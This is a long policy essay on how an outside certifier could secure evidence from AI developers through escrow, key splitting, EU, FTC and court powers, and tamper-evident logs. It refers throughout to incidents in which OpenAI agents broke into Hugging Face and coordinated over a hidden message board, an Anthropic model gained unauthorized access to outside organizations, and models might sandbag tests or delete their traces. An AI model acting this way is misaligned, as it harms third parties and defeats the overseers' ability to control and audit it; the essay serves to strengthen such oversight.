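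The court excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large companies, from the hold. Some business customers also have agreements under which OpenAI never logs their requests or the model's answers, so a hold has no records of them to preserve. OpenAI has since said that it plans to encrypt users' messages so that even the company can't read them. A future hold on those chats might preserve files that neither OpenAI nor a certifier could open.

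The parties dispute whether OpenAI obeyed the order. The Times and the other plaintiffs, who file jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court for sanctions in July. They allege that deletions continued after May 13 and that OpenAI had compressed tens of billions of older logs into an unsearchable form. Wang said at a hearing in February 2026 that there was an "ongoing issue" about compliance. OpenAI has accused the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history" and defended the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it spent producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The compression allegation matters for a trigger even if it proves unfair to OpenAI, because a certifier with a few days to rule gains little from records that take months to unpack. A retention duty should specify how quickly the developer must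 be able to search the records it keeps.

### The 20 million conversations

Besides wanting the logs kept, the news organizations asked to read a sample of 120 million conversations. They settled for OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step, drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the alternatives it offered, including a search for chats that might contain text from Times articles. The plaintiffs rejected these, and in November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations with personal details removed.

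In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99 percent of the 20 million conversations were irrelevant to the claims about ChatGPT's output, and that the plaintiffs conceded this. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. This is a serious privacy argument, but a search run by the company would have found only what the company thought to look for. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for the Hugging Face inquiry missed most of the activity for this reason.

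Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that he found Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy against the logs' relevance. By then OpenAI had delivered a version in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation. News Plaintiffs quote Wang telling OpenAI it had added redactions "to the point that the data is unusable." OpenAI supplied a more readable version on January 22, about twenty months after the plaintiffs first asked for output logs.

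In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In early November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a decision on whether the case needs a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

A random sample suits a copyright case, where the question is how often something happened, but it works poorly for most triggers. If one transcript in a billion shows an agent stealing weights, a random sample of 20 million has a 2 percent chance of including it. A certifier needs the developer to preserve all records from the relevant systems so that it can search around the time and place of the alarm. This can intrude on privacy much less than in the Times case, because the first records to preserve are those of the company's own agents and servers.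 Customers' chats should be included only when the evidence leads to particular accounts.

In the same case, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in November 2024 that OpenAI engineers had erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from a machine set up for inspecting training data. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* gives a different account, in which a change the Times had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and no actual data was lost. Whichever account is right, a certifier's notes and search results should be backed up somewhere the developer doesn't control.

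### Two older arrangements

Escrow is meant to avoid most of this litigation by placing a copy of the records with a third party before a dispute arises. Two existing practices come close to what is required for a trigger.

Software escrow protects a customer that depends on a supplier's program. The supplier deposits its source code with an escrow agent and updates the deposit with each new version. If the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program, the customer can ask for the code. The supplier usually has a week or two to object, and if it does, the agent withholds the code until an arbitrator or a court decides. The customer can pay the agent for increasingly thorough checks, from listing the files to building the program from them and comparing the result with the version in use. Many customers skip the thorough checks and may not discover that part of the deposit is missing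 until they urgently need the code.

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a purpose closer to a certifier's. It requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for themselves and their clients, to keep records of their own conduct for regulators to inspect. They must keep some ledgers for six years and most business messages for three, and the records must be easily accessible for the first two years. From 1997, a firm that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could overwrite or erase. It also had to appoint a third party that could download the records and that promised regulators in writing to hand them over if the firm did not.

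The third party needed working access and a legal promise, not its own copy of the records. This cost less than a second archive, and the firm still couldn't simply refuse access. But access is worth little once the firm's archive no longer exists.

In October 2022 the SEC loosened both requirements. Firms may now use an editable system if it keeps an audit trail of every change and deletion, including when it happened and who made it, so that an examiner can reconstruct the original. They may also replace the third party with one of their own senior executives who has access to the records and promises to supply them. Firms had complained that an outsider with access to all their records was a security risk.

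For an AI trigger, the audit trail is a reasonable option if neither the developer's staff nor its agents can edit it. Replacing the outsider with an executive is not a reasonable option. Regulators inspect a broker-dealer regularly and can put it out of business, while an AI developer facing a certified trigger may have strong reasons to delay, and its executive would be promising to produce evidence against their own company. A more useful part of the 2022 amendment lets a cloud company that stores a broker-dealer's records promise to help regulators access them and not to obstruct that access. AI developers rent a good deal of computing power, and their cloud suppliers could make the same promise to a certifier.

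### How an escrow for a trigger could work

The routine deposit would consist of logs, transcripts, dated test plans, software, and settings. The developer's systems should send logs to the escrow agent automatically, at least every hour, because an AI agent that gains control of a server may try to delete its traces within minutes. Test plans should be deposited before the test begins, to establish whether a run that produced deception was designed to do so. Settings need to be deposited again only when they change. An alarm should trigger a fuller deposit immediately, before anyone decides whether the alarm is real.

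Most of this material would be encrypted when deposited, and an escrow agent can't tell an encrypted log from random noise. So the agent needs to open a small random selection every month or so, ideally with one of the certifier's engineers choosing the files and one of the developer's employees watching. They would confirm that the files are readable, that the timestamps have no gaps, and that the number of transcripts matches an outside figure, such as the cloud company's record of how many machines were running. The count matters because a hash commitment can't reveal a missing file.

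The escrow agent should release the copies when an event occurs that it can recognize without judging the case. This could be a court order, the developer's consent, or a signed request in which the certifier states that it has opened an inquiry and lists the dates and systems for which it needs records. Release should not require proof that the trigger has been met, because the certifier would need the escrowed records to prove it.

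The developer should be able to contest a release, but the software industry's default is wrong for emergencies because an objection that freezes everything for weeks would let a developer outlast most triggers. A better rule would give the developer 24 hours to object before an arbitrator whom both sides chose in advance, and only on the grounds that the request isn't genuine or covers systems outside the agreement. If the arbitrator hasn't ruled in time, the certifier gets the logs and must keep them confidential. Customers whose data appears in the logs should have a say too, probably through a standing privacy lawyer who can ask for names to be masked, since nobody could notify thousands of customers in a day.

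A certifier that can open a company's logs on 24 hours' notice could misuse that power, and the company's rivals would very much like to see what the certifier sees. Limiting each request to named systems and dates helps, as does keeping a permanent record of every file opened.

### Why weights need different treatment

The damage from leaked logs is often repairable. Transcripts may contain working passwords, descriptions of security flaws or private data, and a company can at least replace the passwords and fix the flaws. But nobody can recall stolen weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on.

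The weights are also easy to carry. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a drive the size of a phone and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour. A second copy therefore gives thieves another target, and they will choose the less secure one. Some developers struggle to protect their own frontier models, and few escrow agents could protect one as well as its developer does.

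A full deposit, with weights the agent can open, is the most useful to the certifier, because the certifier can run the model even if the developer deletes its own copy, refuses to cooperate or goes out of business. But the agent must guard one of the most valuable files in the world for years, and the certifier may never need it. This seems justified only at a site that already protects secrets of comparable value, such as a government weapons laboratory. The government would then have a copy of the model, which many developers and foreign governments would find unacceptable.

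Encrypting the deposit and dividing the key among several holders greatly lowers the risk of theft, because a thief would need both the file and enough pieces of the key. But the protection ends at release, when somebody must assemble the key and decrypt the weights on a machine, so the parties need to choose and secure that machine in advance. They also need to confirm that the file contains the right model, either by watching the encryption or by opening the file once as a test.

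The cheapest option is to deposit only a fingerprint of each checkpoint and leave the weights with the developer. The fingerprint is a few dozen characters long and useless to a thief. A fingerprint made before OpenAI encrypted its research model would let a certifier confirm years later that the stored model was the one that ran. If a developer has deleted the checkpoint, though, the fingerprint can prove that the file existed but not how the model behaved.

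A mixture of registration and escrow seems best. Developers could register a fingerprint of every checkpoint they use, with a contractual duty to keep the file for a year. They would deposit an encrypted copy, with a divided key, only for checkpoints involved in an alarm, and would do so within hours. A developer could still delete the weights before depositing them. Preventing that would require depositing every powerful model in advance, which probably isn't worth the added risk of theft while most developers have little to gain from destroying a model that was so expensive to build.

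### Dividing the key

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for dividing a key. Suppose five people each hold a piece, and any three of them can open the deposit. The method treats the key as a number and picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Each holder gets a different point on the parabola. Any three holders can use their points to work out the parabola and find the key. Many parabolas pass through any two points, and with the arithmetic Shamir used, two holders who pool their points learn nothing about the key.

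Now suppose that each holder, when properly asked, cooperates with probability 0.9. The other tenth covers refusal, illness and lost pieces. If the five act independently, the chance that at least three cooperate is

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991,

where 10 and 5 count the ways of choosing exactly three and exactly four holders. Release succeeds 99.1 percent of the time. If all five had to cooperate, it would succeed only 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the time.

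The same calculation gives the risk of corruption. If an outsider can bribe or coerce each holder with probability 0.1, again independently, the outsider has a 0.9 percent chance of getting at least three pieces. The outsider would still need to steal the encrypted file.

| Who can open the deposit | Proper release succeeds | Improper release possible |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 90% | 10% |
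| Any three of five, all independent | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| Any four of five, all independent | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| All five, all independent | 59.0% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five, two in the same faction | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| Any three of five, three in the same faction | 90% | 10% |

The last two rows show how much the arrangement depends on the holders acting independently. If two holders always act together, the risk of improper release roughly triples. If three do, the arrangement is equivalent to having a single holder, because those three can open the deposit on their own and the other two can't open it without them.

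Even those figures are optimistic, since they assume that the faction still cooperates nine times in ten. If three of the holders owe their funding to the developer, they might answer every routine drill for years and then refuse the one time the evidence would shut down the developer's main product. The chance of a proper release would then be close to zero. Three holders from a campaign to halt AI development would create the opposite danger, because they might open the deposit early and sincerely believe that doing so was right.

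When any three of the five pieces are enough, no faction should hold more than two. This limit is hard to apply because factions aren't always obvious. Holders may share a funder, a country, or an employer they hope to join. If all five live in one country, a single court order can stop all of them, and a 5 percent chance of such an order cuts the success rate from 99.1 to about 94 percent. The holders should therefore come from more than one country, be chosen by different bodies, and disclose their financial ties every year. They should check only that the certifier's request is genuine and meets the agreed conditions, and leave the certifier to decide whether the trigger has been met. Otherwise three of them could veto an inquiry because they disagreed with it.

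## Compelling a developer to disclose

Escrow works only with a developer that has agreed to it. If a developer has deposited nothing, or has left out the records that matter, someone with legal authority has to demand them. A certifier set up by private agreement has no such authority, so it would depend on regulators and courts. Their powers differ in which records they cover, how long they take to use, and whether anyone outside government may see the records obtained.

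### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, gives the European Commission several powers over companies that supply general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it request documents and information. Article 92 lets it test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or if it suspects a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. Article 93 lets it require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Article 101 lets it fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

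The Act is vague about what access a test requires. It mentions programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and a company could have argued for months over whether that phrase covers the model's weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on July 20, removes most of the doubt. Under it, access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs, and may extend to everything the company's employees can access. The regulation has been in force since August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

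*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) explains why the power to compel disclosure matters. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had little of the information needed to interpret the results. Under the new regulation, the Commission could ask for more than METR had. It could also ask for more than the outside investigators had in August 2026, when they could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

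These rights mainly cover the model. For most triggers, a certifier would care more about past transcripts and logs, which the Commission would usually have to request under Article 91. The company then searches its own records, as OpenAI did when its first selection of transcripts missed most of the agents' activity. Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission search an office unannounced, which EU competition officials can do.

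The Commission may also order a company to switch off any logging of the Commission's own access. Uuk supports this because a company that could watch the tests might adjust the model to pass them. But the company could later blame the examiners for damage or missing files, and there would be no log to settle the matter. OpenAI and the New York Times have already had such a dispute over a wiped drive. The examiners should therefore keep their own log and give a copy to a third party.

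A certifier could not rely on asking the Commission for its file, because the regulation bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets except in limited circumstances. It would do better to become one of the Commission's independent experts. The Commission can select experts from a standing list, but it must take into account any contracts they have had with AI providers during at least the previous 12 months, which could count against a certifier that developers pay. Even an appointed expert would report to the Commission and need its permission to use the evidence for a separate trigger.

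Refusing access might still be worthwhile for a developer. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. If a pause in training cost the company €10 million a day, the fine would equal the cost of a 60-day pause. Daily penalties would put more pressure on the company, but Uuk complained that neither the Act nor the draft set out when the Commission could impose them, and the final regulation doesn't either. The threat of losing the European market is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

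### The first enforcement test

The Commission's first use of these powers gives some idea of how quickly they work. The day counts in the table start from July 20, when OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Day |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about its agents | 0 |
| August 2 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | 13 |
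| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | 37 |
| October 9 | Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, describes the first information requests | 81 |
| December 6 | The Commission is still assessing the replies | 139 |

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations, both gave the Commission documents voluntarily before it made formal requests. The Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarizes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The formal requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

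Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. If the Commission then reaches preliminary findings, it must give the company at least 21 days to respond before imposing a fine.

The Commission may not have authority over these incidents. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that both incidents fall under this exemption because they happened during tests. The exemption makes sense because companies might run fewer dangerous tests, or keep fewer records of them, if regulators could treat every failed safety test as an offense.

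People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could also point out that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although OpenAI had meant its test to stay in a sandbox. The exemption is harder to argue for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on the market, than for those that ran on the research model, which OpenAI says it never meant to release. No outsider has confirmed this, so the Commission's right to demand evidence may depend partly on evidence that OpenAI holds.

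The Commission has one power designed for emergencies. Before it opens proceedings, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. It could do this within days and without a complete file. Uuk called it arbitrary to limit this power to the period before proceedings open, but the final text keeps the limit. A trigger agreement that expressly covered internal tests would avoid the argument over research.

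### Subpoenas and lawsuits in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has moved at about the same speed. Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) reported its investigation on September 30. The agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands on October 14, day 86. Each runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26.

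A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand, normally within 20 days. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand, and the company faces no penalty until it disobeys the judge's order. The investigation also has to concern consumer protection. When an agent attacks another company's servers, its developer hasn't obviously deceived consumers, unless it had advertised more control over the agent than it had. That may be why the FTC asked for marketing materials.

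Federal law generally requires the FTC to keep the material it collects confidential. The FTC may share it with other law enforcement agencies under certain conditions, but a private certifier would need the developer's consent to see it. The FTC plans to send demands to outside AI organizations, according to Bot Mutiny. A certifier should expect to receive one and should tell its witnesses that it can't promise complete secrecy.

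Lawsuits can give wider access to a company's files. California and the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) have filed suits in which they could use discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other. Discovery can cover documents, data, sworn testimony and sometimes computer systems, if they are relevant to the claims. The usual deadline for answering a document request is 30 days, but the news organizations suing OpenAI waited about twenty months for a readable sample of chats. A company that defies a judge's discovery orders can be fined or even lose the case as a result.

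In an emergency, a judge can act much faster, ordering a company within a day or two to preserve records or produce a few of them early. A judge can also appoint a neutral expert or a special master to examine evidence on the court's behalf, and a certifier could fill that role. But somebody would first have to bring a lawsuit with a plausible legal claim, and the certifier would still need the judge's permission to use confidential evidence for a trigger.

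Criminal investigators can get the evidence fastest. If they show probable cause that a company's servers hold evidence of a crime, a judge can sign a search warrant within hours, and the company gets no warning. Intentionally breaking into another company's computers is a federal crime, though it is unclear whose intent counts when an AI agent does it. Grand jury secrecy and the needs of a prosecution would usually keep investigators from sharing the evidence with a certifier.

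### State reports, pending audits and the White House accord

State AI laws mostly require developers to write reports. Under California's SB 53, as Kodama and Chen explain, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours instead of 15 days. These deadlines are short enough to help a certifier, if a state is willing and able to pass the report on. But the developer writes the report and keeps the underlying logs.

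SB 53 also protects employees who report evidence of a catastrophic danger, which could help a certifier learn what a developer's report omits. The protection applies to California staff who assess or manage risk, and it covers disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't list private certifiers, so an engineer who called one directly might have no protection under these provisions. A trigger agreement should therefore forbid retaliation against staff who speak to the certifier.

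Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits from 2028. An auditor who already knows a developer's systems could save a certifier days of work. However, an auditor who visits on a schedule is unlikely to be there when an incident happens.

The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, would give outsiders better access than these state laws do. A developer could impose only narrow security rules on its licensed verification organization, and the organization would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. After an incident, the Commerce Department could require an extra assessment. A developer that withheld access could be penalized up to $1 million a day for each violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is less than 4 percent of a day's revenue.

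The bill's emergency procedure suits a trigger better than its audits do, because the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model on a preliminary determination, before making a full finding. The order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The order would end if the Secretary could not show that adequate evidence supports it.

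Two other parts of the bill would make an independent trigger harder to establish. The first would make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A federal agency could not enforce a pause on a separate certifier's ruling alone, although companies could still bind themselves by contract. The second would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, incident reporting or outside audits, which could displace much of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

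Congress has not passed the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

The White House accord gives its outside auditors no legal right to any particular log. A company that refused to supply one would risk embarrassment, and perhaps an FTC case if it had misled the public about its audits. A certifier would need the company's agreement to see the auditor's evidence. The companies could easily give it by adding a clause to each auditor's contract that lets the auditor hand specified records to a named certifier.

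### Constitutional limits on US demands

Any new US power to demand records would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which protects companies as well as individuals from unreasonable searches. A written demand can meet this test fairly easily. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the agency must have authority to investigate, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information sought must be reasonably relevant. The agency doesn't need probable cause to believe that anyone broke the law.

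A demand for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 would probably be upheld, while a demand for everything a company knows about AI safety might not. But outsiders may not know which records exist. Few investigators would have thought in July to ask for the disk of a software package server, yet it held the message board OpenAI's agents used to coordinate their attack. A good first demand would therefore be for a list of the systems the agents could reach, and more specific demands could follow.

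Entering an office or logging in to a company's systems without its consent is harder. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court ruled that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to admit them, though they need less evidence to get one than the police would. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a city rule that required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment for refusing.

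A law that fined a developer for every hour it kept a government-backed certifier out would have the same defect, unless the developer could get a hearing first. The hearing can be quick and need not be in court. The hearing requirement has exceptions for genuine emergencies and for closely regulated industries, but the Court in *Patel* counted only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running an automobile junkyard. Designing a trigger that relies on judges adding frontier AI to that list would be unwise.

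A company can't withhold records on the ground that they would incriminate it, because the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination covers only individuals. The Supreme Court has refused it to corporations since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). *Braswell v. United States* (1988) required the person who kept a company's records to produce them even though they might incriminate him, but barred prosecutors from using as evidence against him the fact that he had personally handed them over.

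Engineers and executives can still refuse to answer questions if their answers might expose them to prosecution. A certifier could therefore obtain all the logs but find nobody willing to explain them.

### The accident-investigation model

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, uses a company's knowledge without letting the company write the findings. It usually makes the aircraft's manufacturer and the airline "parties" to an investigation. Their technical staff help gather facts under the direction of an NTSB investigator. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent a party. A company may check the factual record and propose findings, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its board members vote on the probable cause.

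In the inquiry at OpenAI, the company also supplied records and outsiders wrote the report. But OpenAI negotiated the questions, could redact the report, and commented on its tone. The NTSB decides what to investigate and can subpoena a company that doesn't cooperate.

The NTSB can also punish a party by taking away its privileges. In June 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to information from an investigation after the company discussed it with reporters. The same sanction would be sensible in an AI inquiry, because a developer would want to know early what investigators were finding.

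The Boeing case also shows how long a well-established board can wait for evidence. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Two months later, the NTSB's chair told the Senate that Boeing had still not supplied records of earlier work on the panel. Boeing said it had looked for them and believed none existed. The factory's security cameras had recorded over the relevant footage. The board did not determine the probable cause until June 2025, more than 17 months after the accident.

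The Federal Aviation Administration, a separate agency, grounded similar aircraft the day after the accident. It didn't need to know who had worked on the panel, because the hole in the airplane was enough evidence. An AI trigger could work the same way, with an early ruling on whether an agent crossed a defined boundary and a longer inquiry into why. But the NTSB can take possession of the wreckage and the flight recorders that the law requires on airliners. An AI incident may leave no evidence outside the developer's systems, and developers have no equivalent duty to install a sealed recorder.

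### What compulsion can deliver within days

Suppose a certifier has five days to rule. The table compares how the main powers to compel disclosure ordinarily work, though an emergency could speed some of them up.

| Power and user | What it reaches | Likely time | Cost of refusal | Could a certifier receive the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information request, European Commission | Documents and information | Weeks or months | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only as an appointed expert or with permission |
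| Model evaluation, European Commission | The model, weights and hosting systems | The Commission sets the deadline | The same fine; possible market restrictions | As an appointed expert, bound by confidentiality |
| FTC demand | Documents and testimony on consumer protection | Weeks; longer if the company objects | None until it disobeys a court order | With the developer's consent |
| Discovery, parties to a lawsuit | Evidence relevant to the claims | 30 days or more; days if a judge orders it | Court sanctions, including losing the case | With the judge's permission |
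| Search warrant, criminal investigators | The places and data it names | Hours or days | Forced entry; possible prosecution | Usually not |
| Incident reports, California and New York | The developer's own account | 24 hours to 15 days | Civil penalty | Only if the state may share them |
| Verification under the FRONTIER Act (not law) | Records, staff and systems | Possibly immediate, if the verifier is already at work | Up to $1 million a day per violation | If it is the licensed verifier or a subcontractor |
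| Audit under the White House accord | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the contract | No fixed legal penalty | With the company's agreement |

A search warrant is the only compulsory power in force that regularly produces a company's internal records within five days. It is also among the least useful to a certifier, because investigators usually don't share the records. Incident reports can arrive sooner but contain only what the developer chooses to disclose. A judge's emergency order might produce a few important logs in time, but only if a suitable lawsuit were already under way.

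OpenAI's cooperation was quicker than any formal demand. The company agreed to an outside visit on day 9, and the investigators published their report on day 37, seven weeks before the FTC sent its demands. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the regulators, since the European Commission's powers began only on day 13 and OpenAI wanted to cooperate. A developer that expected the evidence to force a long pause might not want to. Even so, based on the record of 2026, a certifier has little reason to expect compelled evidence within a week.

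### Consent given in advance

A developer can remove much of this delay by signing a contract beforehand that admits the certifier. The contract could require access to named systems, records and staff within 24 hours. It could also name a neutral certifier, so no agency would need to share a confidential file. Agreeing beforehand would also avoid most of the constitutional problems, because a company that validly consents to an examination can't easily call it an unreasonable search.

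Enforcing such a promise is harder. Ordinary commercial arbitration is too slow even in its emergency form. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, an emergency arbitrator normally takes office within two days and then has up to 15 days to decide. A trigger agreement would need an arbitrator already in place who could order access within hours.

It would also need a consequence that the developer can't treat as a business expense. Courts often refuse to enforce contractual payments large enough to look like punishment. A cloud company could instead agree to suspend specified training runs if the arbitrator found that the developer had blocked the certifier. This would work only for training on rented machines, and the cloud company might be reluctant to act against one of its largest customers.

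A developer can also give consent by accepting a license. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at operating nuclear power plants, so they know the plant before anything goes wrong. Licensees must give them office space and prompt access to the site. A resident inspector at OpenAI might have seen the warning of June 27, when staff let the cyber test continue. The company discovered the break-in at Hugging Face more than three weeks later. Inspectors should rotate, though, because one who spends years at the same company may become too sympathetic to it.

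A license condition can bind every developer that wants to operate in a country, including those that would refuse to sign a contract. The developers most likely to cause an emergency may be the least willing to sign, and those that do sign may leave when the contract expires. But licensing requires a law, and it gives a government considerable power over companies that might criticize or disappoint it. Foreign governments may also doubt that an inspector from the developer's own country is neutral.

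Contractual access is the better tool for the first few days, with statutory powers as a backup for developers that refuse and outside companies that never signed a contract. A legislature could combine the two by letting agencies share specified evidence with an approved certifier under the same confidentiality duties. That would be a small legal change compared with creating a new investigative agency, and it would remove one of the main weaknesses of the existing powers.

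### Records held abroad

US courts can generally order a company under their jurisdiction to produce records it controls, even if the servers are in another country. The CLOUD Act of 2018 made this explicit for certain orders to communications and cloud companies. But complying may break another country's law. China's Data Security Law forbids organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval, and EU privacy law restricts transfers of personal data in response to foreign orders. US judges weigh such conflicts case by case.

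If the company that controls the records is also abroad, prosecutors usually have to ask its government for help. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests from other countries.

The European Commission faces the same problem with American developers. It can't send officials to search an office in San Francisco, so it depends on threats of fines and exclusion from the European market. Those threats would have little effect on a developer that used its most dangerous model only internally and sold nothing in Europe.

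A trigger agreement can reduce the problem by requiring each developer to keep copies of the listed records in a country where the certifier can obtain them quickly, and to accept the jurisdiction of that country's courts. The developer should also obtain any government approval required for the transfer before the agreement takes effect. Without it, a Chinese developer might not be legally able to keep a promise to release logs within 24 hours.

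## Checking that logs are complete and unaltered

A certifier that obtains a developer's records, whether through escrow, a contract or a court, must still decide how far to trust them. Cryptography can show very reliably whether anyone has changed a record since a known moment, but it can't detect a record that was false from the start or an event that nobody logged. A certifier has to find those by rerunning the model or comparing the logs with records that someone else kept.

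### Fingerprints, chains and trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a fingerprint of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in a thousand-page log gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows how to find two files with the same one. To check a hash commitment, the certifier recomputes the log's fingerprint and compares it with the one the developer published earlier.

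A rival could work out the contents of a short record from its fingerprint. If a record contains only the number of megabytes an agent sent, the rival could compute the fingerprint of every plausible number and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to each record and revealing the string only to the certifier.

A hash chain ties the records of a log together, because each fingerprint covers both the new record and the previous fingerprint. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, gives the rule as

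ℓⱼ = H(ℓⱼ₋₁ ∥ eⱼ),

where eⱼ is record number j, H is the hash function, ∥ joins two strings end to end, and ℓ₀ is a string of zeros. The last value depends on every record and on their order. Kao proves that two different logs can't end in the same value unless someone has broken the hash function. If they did, anyone working backward from the shared ending would reach a step with different inputs and the same output, which is what a sound hash function makes infeasible to find.

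Checking one record in a chain means recomputing every later link. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The developer fingerprints each record, then fingerprints those fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single value, the root, is left.

In this example, an agent made four transfers, and each record is the number of megabytes sent in one transfer. A toy hash function keeps the arithmetic short. It turns a record into a fingerprint by multiplying it by 7 and keeping the last two digits. It combines a pair of fingerprints by adding 3 times the left one to 7 times the right one and again keeping the last two digits.

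| | Original log | Third record changed |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 12, 40, 90, 8 | 12, 40, 9, 8 |
| Fingerprints of records | 84, 80, 30, 56 | 84, 80, 63, 56 |
| Fingerprints of pairs | 12, 82 | 12, 81 |
| Root | 10 | 03 |

If the developer has published a root of 10 and someone later changes the 90 to a 9 to hide a large transfer, the recomputed root no longer matches the published one. A forger could restore the toy function's root by adjusting another record, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256.

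The developer can also show that the 90-megabyte record is in the tree without revealing the other three. It gives the certifier the record, the neighboring fingerprint, 56, and the other pair's fingerprint, 12. The certifier computes the record's fingerprint, 30, combines it with 56 to get 82, and combines 82 with 12 to get 10. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so 21 would be enough for the 1.2 million entries on the message board that OpenAI's agents used. *Right to History* (2026), a design for recording agents' actions, cites earlier work in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took only 3 kilobytes.

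### Timestamps and witnesses

These methods don't work if the developer holds the only copy of the root, because the developer could change a record and recompute the whole tree. Someone else has to hold a copy too, and it matters when they received it. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing the records of agent runs, traces the idea of linking timestamps with hashes to the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta. In the usual modern version, a timestamping service receives a fingerprint, adds the time and signs both.

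A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time. For the deception trigger, this would help a certifier check whether a test plan predates the test. But a developer could timestamp two plans, one for an ordinary test and one for a test designed to elicit deception, and later reveal whichever was more convenient. The trigger agreement should therefore allow only one timestamped plan per test, filed under the test's number, and require the developer to reveal every plan filed under that number.

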